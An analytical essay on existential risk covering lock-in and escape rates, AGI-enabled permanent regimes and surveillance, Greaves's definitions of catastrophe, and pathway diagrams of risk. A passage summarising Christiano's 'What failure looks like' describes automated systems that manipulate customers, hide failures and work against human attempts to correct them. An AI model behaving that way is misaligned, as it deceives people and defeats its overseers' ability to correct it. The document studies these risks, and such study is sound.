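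The escape rate may also fall over time. The chance of lasting T years is then e^(−H), where H is the integral of h over those years, and if h falls fast enough, a state can have a good chance of lasting for ever. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are fairly sure of ten years in power use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. If each stage is twice as long as the last, 27 stages add up to more than a billion years. With a 5 per cent risk of losing power in each stage, the rulers would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting that long, and with a 1 per cent risk, a 76 per cent chance. If they instead faced a 5 per cent risk in every decade, they would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

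MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. The counterpart to Bostrom's argument is therefore that each time a fragile state breaks, society has another chance to enter a stable one. This argument gives no reason to expect the final state to be bad, since a flourishing mature civilisation could be just as stable as a tyranny.

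### What could lower the rate

Permanence requires something to suppress every cause of change at once. If a state can end in several independent ways, the rate at which it ends is the sum of their separate rates. A regime that removed the danger from foreign enemies and old age, but still had a 0.01 per cent chance each year of losing power in a coup, would last 10,000 years on average.

Foreign rivals are the most obvious reason that regimes fall or change, and a world government would have none. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Rivals can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. They also mention Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while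 it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

A flawed state might become permanent even without a world government. Forethought considers a future in which defence is much easier than attack, perhaps because star systems are very hard to conquer. Whoever claimed a system first, or bought it at auction, could then keep it indefinitely. The division of power at the time of settlement would persist, and if that division was bad enough, the result could be a permanently flawed realisation.

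A regime could also fall to rebellion at home, because a ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can launch a coup or stand aside while others do. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could replace all of them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It could also assign one loyal AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about 88,000 dollars per person per year, more than most people earn. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued, the same surveillance would cost between 290 and 15,000 dollars after ten years. They expect a regime could manage with much less surveillance,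 as long as it stopped people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space.

Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that death matters less, since the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible, because many dictators fall to coups long before they grow old, while Caplan was discussing party-states that outlived their founders. For a regime that has already dealt with coups and rivals, succession may well be the largest remaining danger.

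MacAskill describes several ways a regime could become permanent. Medicine might stop a dictator from ageing, or he might copy his mind into a computer and fill the army and police with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation to share their values. Citizens would then sincerely approve of the regime, so it would have little need to spy on them. The same technology could stop moral views from changing in a free society, if parents chose to have children who agreed with them and if moral progress depends on new generations thinking differently.

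Digital copying could then preserve a regime's values more exactly than any written constitution. If a stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping during some period, the majority of three independent copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. The system repairs the damaged copies before the next period begins. Keeping the copies far apart protects against earthquakes and meteors, which could otherwise damage several at once. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could use these methods to preserve entire minds for millions or billions of years and ask them to rule on new cases. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

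Storing an AI perfectly does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. An AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning may change its values if they are spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for every important decision, briefing several copies in different ways and letting them vote. The institution could also refuse to think about anything that might change its mind, even if this ended progress in philosophy. At the extreme, it could halt technological development so that it never faced a case its founders had not foreseen. If it did this far below technological maturity, it would create a plateau to protect its values, and it might be unable to leave the Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

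### How likely is lasting lock-in?

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gives one of the few numerical estimates: a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. This is a personal judgement, and in the passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, he admits that it involves a good deal of guesswork. Like Bostrom, he warns that a world government meant to prevent other catastrophes could lead to a worse one.

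A regime that lasts a thousand years need not be permanent. If a regime has an even chance of lasting that long and its escape rate is constant, it has only about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten thousand years. Caplan's 5 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the probability he could give to a permanent totalitarian government arising in the period he considers. With the credences used above, 90 per cent on an escape rate of 0.1 per cent a year and 10 per cent on a rate of practically zero, about 23 per cent of the regimes that reached their thousandth year would be nearly permanent. Applying that share to Caplan's 5 per cent would give a permanent regime a probability of about 1 per cent.

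MacAskill expects much more to be settled soon. He thinks the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. The future could equally settle into something good, so this figure is not a probability of catastrophe. He argues that AGI is likely to arrive within decades and to speed up technological change so much that one country or alliance becomes dominant. Its leaders would have strong motives to secure their position, as people in power have usually tried to do. Each step is open to dispute, and he says he is not confident that these events will happen.

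80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime trying to lock itself in would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. Finnveden and colleagues could accept this, since they argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and discuss its likelihood only briefly. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

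The historical record looks much less favourable to permanence. In highlights from a draft of his chapter, posted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. The Communist Party held power in Russia for 74 years. If that were the average duration and the escape rate were constant, a regime would have about one chance in 740,000 of lasting a thousand years. The escape rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 200,000 to give a regime an even chance of lasting ten million years.

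Defenders of the lock-in argument reply that those regimes had rivals, mortal leaders and human soldiers, and that future regimes might have none of them. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that past escape rates may not apply to future regimes. It doesn't provide an observed case of a low rate. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, named lock-in as a weak point of his argument in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it too argues from what engineers could in principle build.

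Internal decay is harder to dismiss for the same reason. Majority voting among copies works only if their errors are independent. Identical copies share every design flaw, and a single argument or piece of malicious software might corrupt all of them. If such a shared failure had a one in a million chance of occurring each year, the regime would last at most a million years on average, however many copies it had. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity could be a particular problem where power is very centralised, and that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

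Values might also drift in a particular direction. If careful reflection leads people with very different starting points to similar moral conclusions, an institution that kept reasoning about ethics would gradually abandon its founders' mistakes. A wide variety of values could then persist only among institutions that refused to reflect. Honest mistakes would therefore be less likely to become permanent, but a dictator who wanted to keep his values would have reason to forbid the reflection.

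Outside shocks matter mostly over the longest periods. An AI civilisation could survive an asteroid or a volcanic winter by using energy sources that do not depend on sunlight, so Ord's rate for natural risks would overstate the danger to it. Aliens are the main exception, because they could be more powerful than the regime at first contact. Hanson and colleagues estimate that first contact is at least hundreds of millions of years away, and a bad regime could waste a great deal before then.

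### Permanent as "very probably lasting"

No mechanism brings the escape rate to exactly zero, so no state would meet a definition that required escape to be impossible. Greaves counts the dictatorship in her example as an existential catastrophe despite its 1 per cent chance of overthrow, but one common reading of "potential" would exclude it.

On that reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. If a free future is worth 100, humanity's potential is 100 before the takeover and still 100 afterwards, because somebody might overthrow the dictator. Greaves adds that, taken strictly, the definition would not even count extinction as a loss of potential, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. One could count only realistic possibilities, but that means judging how probable each one is, so it is simpler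 to use the probabilities themselves.

Greaves also rejects a reading, which Ord considered, that takes potential to be the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Under a locked-in dictatorship, humanity will not follow that course, so assuming that it will leaves the catastrophe out of the assessment. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

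Her formula can show how low the escape rate must be. Take a civilisation on Earth that would otherwise produce value evenly for a billion years. A dictatorship produces nothing while it lasts, and everything recovers when it ends. With T equal to a billion years, the expected share of value lost is

(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

The expected loss exceeds 90 per cent only if h is below about 2 in 10 billion a year, and 50 per cent only if h is below about 1.6 in a billion. If the dictatorship has an even chance of lasting the whole billion years, the expected loss is 72 per cent, so the takeover meets Greaves's lower threshold for a catastrophe but not her higher one. For a civilisation that could settle space, most of the value would come later, so the dictatorship would have to last correspondingly longer to cause the same percentage loss.

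If the unlikely overthrow did happen, Greaves would describe it as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. "Permanent" then describes a state's prospects when it begins, not how long it actually lasts. Several definitions of lock-in also refer to prospects. One collected in *What is lock-in* says that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The required duration depends on the purpose. *Here Are The Pathways* requires only centuries, which would be far too short for an existential catastrophe.

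A definition based on probability also covers rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill objects that defining lock-in as the inability to leave a state excludes these rulers, whom he regards as a central case. A whole society's free refusal to resume research still counts as a pause, because its members can change their minds and act accordingly. If only the rulers can lift a ban and nobody can overrule them, everyone else has lost that ability.

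The choice of probabilities still matters. If people are 90 per cent confident that the escape rate is 0.1 per cent a year and 10 per cent confident that it is practically zero, the expected loss over a billion years is about 10 per cent. Greaves's preferred version uses the evidence people have at the time, so it does not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, even though there is a one in ten chance that it will never end. Finnveden and colleagues use a more objective probability, the one an observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. On their approach, the regime either is or is not very stable, and people at the time are 10 per cent confident that it is. The takeover then carries a 10 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe that may already have happened, which fits the ordinary distinction between risk and catastrophe better.

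## Causal-pathway diagrams and what their authors left out

A dictatorship that makes itself permanent can be an existential catastrophe even if it takes power without killing anyone. Many models of existential risk instead assume that something begins to do damage, the damage spreads, and people have several chances to stop it. A causal-pathway diagram shows this sequence as a row of boxes joined by one-way arrows. Each box stands for a step towards catastrophe, and each intervention points to the step it could prevent or make less harmful.

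### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that most harmful processes pose essentially no risk of extinction because a process must get past three layers of defence to cause it. The first is prevention, since people tend to avoid or discourage what hurts them. The second is response, since people may cooperate to contain a process once it does obvious harm. A process must get past both to become a global catastrophe. The third is resilience, since people live all over the planet and some are isolated or have years of stored food. To overcome it, the process must either kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery.

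Each risk belongs to three classes, one for each layer.

| Step | Layer of defence | How a risk can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Prevention | It is natural; or a few people cause it without foreseeing the harm (unseen), by accident or out of malice; or many people cause it unknowingly (latent), by failing to cooperate (commons) or by fighting (conflict) |
| Scaling | Response | It is global from the start (large), grows enormously in one or a few steps (leverage), or grows through many smaller steps (cascading) |
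| Endgame | Resilience | It is everywhere (ubiquity), travels with people (vector), hunts them down (agency), ruins their environment (habitat), or removes an ability they need to survive (capability) |

Two nuclear wars can fall into different classes in this scheme. If a false alarm starts a war and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone, the risk is an accident that scales by leverage and ends by destroying the habitat. If a conventional war escalates instead, and the survivors never rebuild and later die in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided, the risk is a conflict that scales by leverage and ends through a lost capability. Better warning systems would help prevent the first war, while support for rebuilding would matter more after the second.

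To calculate the probability of extinction from a given risk, let c be the probability that it causes a catastrophe within some period, such as this century. Let g be the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

If c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05, p is 0.001. The three layers need not be independent, because g and e are conditional on the risk having already got past the earlier layers. Using the average value of e for all global catastrophes would be a mistake if the one in question were unusually deadly.

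Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, to 0.05 per cent. But taking four percentage points off c lowers p to 0.06 per cent, taking them off g lowers it to 0.08 per cent, and taking them off e lowers it to 0.02 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times one could halve each probability with the available money.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect each layer to have diminishing returns, so a large enough budget should usually cover all three. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs 1 million dollars, the second 2 million and the third 4 million. Spending 7 million on a single layer buys three halvings and reduces p to an eighth. Spreading the same money over all three layers buys five halvings and reduces p to a thirty-second. The advice changes if one layer is nearly hopeless. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global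 catastrophe, so they would spend on deflecting the asteroid and on securing food supplies, but not on the step in between.

The formula treats one risk at a time and leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. The paper does discuss conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as bad global governance. If a breakdown in cooperation raised each of the three probabilities by half, p would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 0.34 per cent.

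The path ends at extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that classifying other existential risks is beyond the scope of their paper. They include the collapse of civilisation because it could leave humanity too weak to survive a later disaster. Their examples of lost capabilities also include a change to a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances, which might take hundreds or thousands of years to lead to extinction. A stagnant global regime could fit this description, but it would matter in this model only because it made extinction more likely. A regime that kept its people alive for a billion years would matter very little.

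### From a discovery to an existential catastrophe

In their Convergence Analysis post *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, Aird, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2020) name *Defence in Depth* as an influence. Their path ends at existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so it can include futures in which humanity survives. They also divide the beginning of the path into smaller steps because they are mainly interested in dangers from new technology.

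Their running example is an engineered pathogen. They think it is not enough to say that bioengineering could lead to extinction, because a new pathogen may not cause a pandemic and a pandemic may not cause extinction. Bioengineering research may be less dangerous than it seems if civilisation would probably survive a pandemic or recover from a collapse. If it is dangerous, changing what researchers publish might be easier than stopping the research. The main row of the diagram has six boxes.

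| Box | What happens | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Development of hazardous information | Somebody has an idea or makes a discovery that could enable catastrophic harm | Researchers carry out risky work on a pathogen |
| 2. Spreading | Other people obtain the information because somebody shares it, leaks it by mistake or fails to protect it from hackers | The findings reach other groups |
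| 3. Implementation | Somebody uses the information in the real world | A group stockpiles the pathogen |
| 4. Harmful event | Harm actually occurs, on any scale from one death to billions | An outbreak begins and may become a pandemic |
| 5. Civilisational collapse | Population or social complexity falls drastically across essentially the whole world for an extended time | The pandemic brings down civilisation |
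| 6. Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out early, or permanently loses most of its potential | The survivors die out or never rebuild |

Three further arrows bypass some of these boxes. One runs from development to implementation, because the people who make a discovery may use it themselves, as when military scientists deliberately release a pathogen they developed. Keeping the information secret from everyone else would not prevent that. Another runs from development to the harmful event, for accidents such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. The last runs from the harmful event to existential catastrophe, for disasters with no distinct period of collapse. The post's example is a physics experiment that makes life on Earth impossible, which Aird and colleagues chose to illustrate the point, not because they consider it likely.

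These arrows change how the total risk is calculated, because the probabilities of separate routes have to be added. A pandemic might have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction directly and a 10 per cent chance of causing a collapse, from which humanity would have a 20 per cent chance of never recovering. The second route contributes 2 per cent, so the total is 3 per cent. If better seed banks halved the chance of never recovering, the total would fall to 2 per cent. An analyst who overlooked the direct route would think the seed banks had halved the whole risk, from 2 per cent to 1.

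Aird and colleagues attach three broad types of intervention to the boxes. Prevention comes before any harm has occurred. It includes better information security, safer laboratories, and restrictions on the equipment people would need to use a dangerous discovery. Mitigation limits harm once it has begun, starting with the first death from a pathogen, for example, or the first nuclear explosion in an inhabited area. The ability to develop treatments quickly is therefore mitigation, even if it stops an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. The third type improves the odds of recovery after a collapse, for instance by storing seeds. Refuges count as both mitigation and recovery, since they could help civilisation survive a disaster and help rebuild it if it collapsed.

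An intervention can make a step less likely or change how it happens. If researchers chose their projects more carefully, they might not do the risky research at all, or fewer groups might do it, with more caution and a less dangerous pathogen.

The full diagram adds natural events, such as asteroid impacts, and "other risky human actions" as sources of danger. The second category covers dangers that are easier to analyse without tracing the spread of information. Aird and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war in which advanced technology was not particularly important. They admit that even this war could be traced back to the invention of nuclear weapons, but they think it is fairly different from a danger that arises from a new technology. Preventing an asteroid impact has little in common with preventing a laboratory accident, but the same refuge could be useful after either.

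These additions bring the total to eight boxes, not counting the interventions. One commenter on the post had drawn a causal map of all global risks and found it had too many tangled elements to read easily. He recommended maps with fewer than ten elements.

The diagram can also help people see where they disagree. In a reply to another comment, Aird suggests that researchers could assign a probability to each arrow or argue about which arrows belong there. Two people might agree on the total risk only because their differences cancel out. In the simpler three-step model, for example, one person might give the steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and another 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Both would put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent. But the second person thinks a catastrophe is a tenth as likely to start and much harder to stop once it has started, which could explain why the two recommend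 different interventions.

### Why both kinds of collapse fit

Aird and colleagues say their diagrams apply most clearly to three of Bostrom's types: extinction, unrecovered collapse and recurrent collapse. Humanity survives for a long time in the last two, so survival does not separate the types that fit the diagrams well from the others.

Unrecovered collapse fits the diagram closely. A harmful event brings down civilisation, and the collapse becomes an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovers. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would follow the same path through the diagram whether the survivors died out or lived for a million years as hunter-gatherers. Efforts to prevent the pandemic, contain it or help people rebuild would help in either case.

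One can also study what would turn a collapse into an existential catastrophe, the step shown by the last arrow. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) do so in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, which influenced the diagrams. They consider agriculture essential to rebuilding an advanced civilisation. The first generations after a collapse would remember that farming works and might still have modern crops, which yield far more than their wild ancestors. Later generations might find that damaged soil had recovered, but by then the crops could have died out. Seed banks would help by preserving the crops until people could use them.

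A long period without farming need not be permanent. Farming began in the present warm period between ice ages, which has had an unusually stable climate. Baum and colleagues roughly estimate that one in three such periods may be suitable for developing agriculture, though they say the data are too sparse for reliable conclusions. Warm periods come about every 100,000 years, so suitable ones would be about 300,000 years apart on average. By Bostrom's standards that is a brief delay. The greater danger is extinction, because a small population could die out in the meantime.

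Recurrent collapse fits less neatly. Each fall of civilisation passes through the harmful-event and collapse boxes, but a civilisation that recovers then faces the same dangers again, and the diagram has no arrow leading back to the start. The omission can matter a good deal. Suppose every civilisation has an even chance of collapsing before it reaches technological maturity, and every collapse has a 10 per cent chance of being final. One pass through the diagram gives a 5 per cent risk of a final collapse. But there is also a 45 per cent chance that humanity collapses, recovers and has to start again. Counting all the later attempts, the risk is

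0.05 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.091

or about 9 per cent. In Bostrom's recurrent collapse, recovery is much more reliable and maturity much harder to reach. If humanity always recovered but had only one chance in a thousand of reaching maturity between collapses, it would go through about a thousand collapses on average before it succeeded. If each cycle lasted 10,000 years, that would take ten million years.

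One could represent recurrent collapse by placing copies of the diagram end to end. Baum and colleagues do something similar in a figure where survivors stay in a reduced state, rebuild, or suffer another catastrophe after rebuilding. But the copies would differ, because one collapse can affect the chances of the next, for instance by leaving fewer resources to rebuild with. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that a collapse from which humanity recovers could affect every step of later risks in ways that are hard to predict. They apparently count recurrent collapse as a good fit because their boxes describe each collapse, though not the cycle.

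### The list of exclusions

Aird and colleagues end their explanation of the diagrams with a list of things they did not design them to capture:

- "slow" catastrophes, such as global warming or the depletion of some natural resources, as opposed to "fast" ones such as pandemics and nuclear wars;
- existential risks of the plateauing, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination types;
- other concerns about the long-term future, such as reaching especially good futures;
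- feedback loops, other effects that run backwards along the path, and interactions between different risks;
- quantitative estimates of risks or of the cost-effectiveness of interventions.

The authors give the three types a single line, with no explanation. They list slow catastrophes separately, so they do not seem to have excluded the three types just for being slow. They took the distinction between fast and slow from Baum and colleagues, who say that slow catastrophes give people more time to adapt but may create more durable conditions. A plateau might well be slow, but a hostile alien fleet could ruin a mature civilisation's home planet very quickly.

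Immediately after the list, Aird and colleagues say they expect the diagrams could capture some of these things, serve as a useful starting point for thinking about them, or work well for them after some changes. They do not say which of the three types they have in mind, if any. They illustrate an adaptation only for quantitative estimates. They would start with the diagram, break parts of it down further for the scenario, and eventually move to Guesstimate, a program for calculating with uncertain numbers. One of their suggestions for future work is to explore which risks call for substantially different diagrams or approaches.

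Convergence Analysis therefore claimed only that its diagrams were not designed for plateauing, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, not that they cannot show them. It also listed quantitative estimates among the things the diagrams were not designed for, yet it sketched how to produce them. The claim that the diagrams cannot show these three types of risk needs separate reasons.

One of their notes even suggests that part of the diagram would suit a plateau. They think the diagrams would probably also be useful for plans, ideologies and false information, which people would still have to develop, spread and implement before a catastrophe could result. For example, a philosopher might devise a doctrine that calls for a permanent worldwide ban on new technology, a political movement might spread it, and a world government might put it into practice. These steps fit easily into the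 first three boxes. The fourth requires a harmful event, which Aird and colleagues define as one in which "physical or other injury or damage" occurs. If people welcomed the ban and went on living much as before, it would be hard to say what belonged in that box.

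## Why the three types fit a pathway diagram badly

A pathway diagram has a box for the harmful event, and a ban on new technology that people welcomed would leave that box empty. There are at least four other reasons to think that pathway diagrams suit these futures badly. Convergence Analysis gave no reasons for excluding the three types, so all five arguments are reconstructions. Most of their premises come from published work that defines or classifies catastrophes, but that work does not apply the premises to diagrams of these types.

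### A plateau as something that never happens

One argument starts from the missing event:

1. A pathway diagram needs an initiating event, a first distinct event that does harm.
2. On a plateau, technology never rises past a certain level.
3. The fact that something never happens is not an event, and it need not result from one.
4. A plateau can therefore come about without anything that belongs in the box for the harmful event.

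The idea that a failure to happen is not an event comes from Greaves's discussion of space settlement. She thinks it natural, though not required, to count the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event. Never founding one would be a "non-event in the literal sense". In this usage, never settling space could not be an existential catastrophe, even though settling it could be an existential eucatastrophe.

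The size of the loss does not explain the difference. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity settles space, 10 if it never does and nothing if it goes extinct now. If humanity has an even chance of settling space or never doing so, the expected value is 55. Becoming certain never to settle space would lower that to 10, a loss 82 per cent as large as the loss from extinction. This is well above Greaves's lower threshold of 50 per cent, so never settling space is ruled out as an existential catastrophe only because it is not an event. The same reasoning applies to never reaching technological maturity.

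Greaves adds that an event could make settlement much less likely and could itself be an existential catastrophe. This qualification suggests the best objection to the claim that the three types fit the diagram badly, which is that a plateau can begin with a decision or a takeover. A coup that installs a world government hostile to technology would be an event with a specific date, and so would a treaty that permanently bans research. The treaty might not injure anyone, but one could define the diagram's event box to include it.

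Greaves considers a rule under which an event is a catastrophe only if the badness lies in the event itself, as with the deaths in a tsunami. The rule would exclude even extinction and permanent totalitarian rule, because most of the loss they cause is spread across the whole future. That is a reason to let the diagram's catastrophe box hold any event that leads to a huge loss of future value, whether or not it hurts anyone at the time.

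That definition would be too wide without a limit. In another of her examples, somebody helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is born and so leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. If the box holds only events that lower the expected value of the future, it includes the treaty but excludes the good deed, because nobody could have predicted the takeover.

The new definition does not help when progress fades, for instance because people have too few children to keep up the supply of researchers. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause or an effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Anna goes on holiday and does not water her plant, which dies. Her failure to water it looks like both an effect of the holiday and a cause of the death. This is puzzling if only events can be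 causes and effects, so some philosophers say that facts can be too. Others, such as David Armstrong, deny that omissions have any real causal force.

Drawing a diagram does not require settling this question. The same entry describes causal models made of variables, which often represent whether a certain event occurs. One box could represent whether anybody restarts research, and its value could be "no".

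Deciding which absences to draw is harder. Anna's neighbours did not water the plant either, but we would normally leave them out, presumably because it was not their job. If research dies out over ten generations, millions of people in each generation could have helped to revive it, and none of their omissions stands out as the step to prevent. An analyst could attach a general measure, such as support for families, to the whole period, but the diagram would then show the period as one large box with no steps inside it.

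Even a plateau with a clear beginning lasts only if certain later events don't happen. Suppose a regime's surveillance prevents a rebellion that would have restored research. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the surveillance prevents something that would have prevented the plateau from continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of James Bond shooting down a missile that would have stopped a villain from blacking out Europe. Bond seems to be a cause of the blackout, although no physical process connects him to it. A diagram that shows only what happens would include the regime's takeover but omit the rebellions that never took place, whose absence explains why the plateau lasts.

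This argument applies best to plateaus that nobody chooses. It also applies to some unconsummated realisations, because if humanity never puts its technology to good use, that is also a non-event. It does not apply to subsequent ruination, because Bostrom's definition requires later developments to ruin humanity's prospects.

### A catastrophe that nobody notices

Aird observes in Convergence Analysis' essay on definitions that people usually discuss existential catastrophes as fairly discrete events with clear start and end points and noticeable destruction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thinks the term should also cover cases in which nothing looks like a catastrophe.

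Such cases make a pathway diagram hard to use while events unfold. The diagram matches interventions to boxes, so its users need to know which box humanity has reached. They cannot know this if humanity can enter a permanently bad state without any visible sign.

Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case illustrates the problem. Powerful AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows. The resistance believes it is still limiting the damage, although the catastrophe is already complete.

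If the resistance learns that the regime is permanent, that discovery does not belong on the path to catastrophe. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if it is not and nothing if it is. The value they expect is 90 before they discover the lock-in and zero afterwards, so on this calculation the discovery looks like a catastrophe. On Greaves's preferred calculation, which counts only what an event causes, the expected value stays at 90. Because the arrows in a causal diagram stand for causes rather than evidence, anyone drawing one has to follow her method.

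Ord's way of dating catastrophes can even reverse the order of the boxes. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that people today might all but lock in a climate disaster for the future. The existential catastrophe could then be happening now, because now is when humanity would lose its potential. His estimates for the next 100 years therefore include delayed catastrophes whose point of no return falls within that period. The diagram puts harm to people before the permanent loss, but on Ord's dating humanity could lose its future generations before it suffers most of the harm.

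*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future that may have no such turning point, even a hidden one. Machine learning makes measurable goals easier to pursue, and the gap between these goals and what people really want grows. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. Law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. For a while, people correct such problems, and they really do get richer. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and the automated systems pursuing these simple goals work against large-scale attempts to fix it.

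Well-informed people in this world would disagree about whether it was going well. Christiano thinks there may be no single point when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Humans gradually lose any real influence over where society is heading, and by the time civilisation spreads through the stars, our present values are only one weak force among many. If most of the possible value is lost as a result, this is a flawed realisation.

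Greaves considers a definition that could cover such a decline without giving it a date. An existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated from objective chances rather than anyone's beliefs, falls by a large enough fraction. If every decade removes 5 per cent of the remaining value, half is gone after about 14 decades and nine-tenths after about 45. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs over the full 45 decades, though not within any single decade.

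An analyst can still draw pathway diagrams for these three types, because a diagram can include states that nobody observes. Diagrams of pandemics already do. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread further before people recognise the danger. An analyst could also draw one box for the dictator's takeover and another for the point at which his rule becomes permanent, whether or not anyone would notice the second.

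The argument is therefore more that a diagram would have limited use than that nobody could draw one. A hidden epidemic eventually makes people ill, so researchers can work out when it began and improve their estimates for the next one. But people might never discover a secret lock-in, and there would be no later one to improve estimates for. All three types can have this problem, since people may mistake a plateau for a pause and a mature civilisation may decay too slowly for anyone to notice, although an alien attack on humanity's home planet would be easy to notice.

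### An outcome that depends on values

People might also disagree about whether a diagram ends in catastrophe even if it shows every step correctly, because Bostrom defines flawed realisation and subsequent ruination by the value that humanity realises or loses.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a pandemic permanently destroys civilisation, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity instead turns itself into blissful software minds with no interest in art or knowledge. Two analysts accept every box and probability in the pathway diagram. One thinks only happiness matters, so she counts the blissful minds as a success and puts the total existential risk at 5 per cent. The other thinks such a future lacks most of what matters, so he puts the total at 25 per cent.

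They will also disagree about what to do. The second analyst will think that a campaign that halves the chance of the blissful future lowers the risk from 25 to 15 per cent. The first will think that it leaves the risk unchanged and makes a wonderful future ten percentage points less likely. Subsequent ruination can raise the same problem. If a mature civilisation merged with an alien one and gave up its old way of life, some people would call this ruin and others progress.

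Plateauing mostly avoids the difficulty, because its definition is descriptive. But the last box in the diagrams is labelled "existential catastrophe", and Bostrom's definition of that term refers to "desirable" future development. Someone who would welcome a contented plateau could object to this label, but would have no reason to object if the box were labelled "permanent end of technological progress".

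Analysts could do the same for the other two types by describing the final state neutrally, or they could agree on a theory of value before they start. Greaves discusses how to replace evaluative terms with descriptive ones that pick out the most important cases. She also suggests keeping "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and using it to decide which events, such as lock-in through AI, deserve a separate, less value-laden analysis. Analysts might then label the last box "one regime controls all advanced AI and nobody can remove it" and let readers judge how bad that would be.

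This answers most of the argument, but values still affect which outcomes people think of drawing. Greaves acknowledges that a descriptive definition reflects the values and factual beliefs of whoever writes it, and that it usually covers fewer cases. One of Ord's examples of a dystopia, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is a world that forever fails to recognise some key form of harm or injustice. The people drawing the diagram might have the same blind spot, and neutral wording would not help them then because they would never draw a box for that world.

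### Nothing to respond to

Even an accurate diagram is less useful if most of the interventions attached to it no longer work. A contented plateau might cause no harm that its inhabitants would recognise, so the response layer of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would never be used, and there would be nothing to rebuild afterwards. That would leave prevention as almost the only defence. The same could be true of a rich economy run by unconscious machines.

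Their formula was meant for extinction, but it can be adapted to plateaus. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century that the world adopts a permanent ban on research. If response would end the ban half the time, and recovery would end it half the time when response fails, the risk of a permanent plateau is 0.25 per cent, and improving prevention, response or recovery would reduce it. If response and recovery never work, the risk is 1 per cent, and only prevention can reduce it.

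Prevention may also be unusually weak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect people to avoid processes that harm them, and to recognise and scale up those that help them. If a research ban brought peace, or unconscious machines made everybody rich, people would have good reasons to spread them, so the habits that normally protect us would make the catastrophe more likely.

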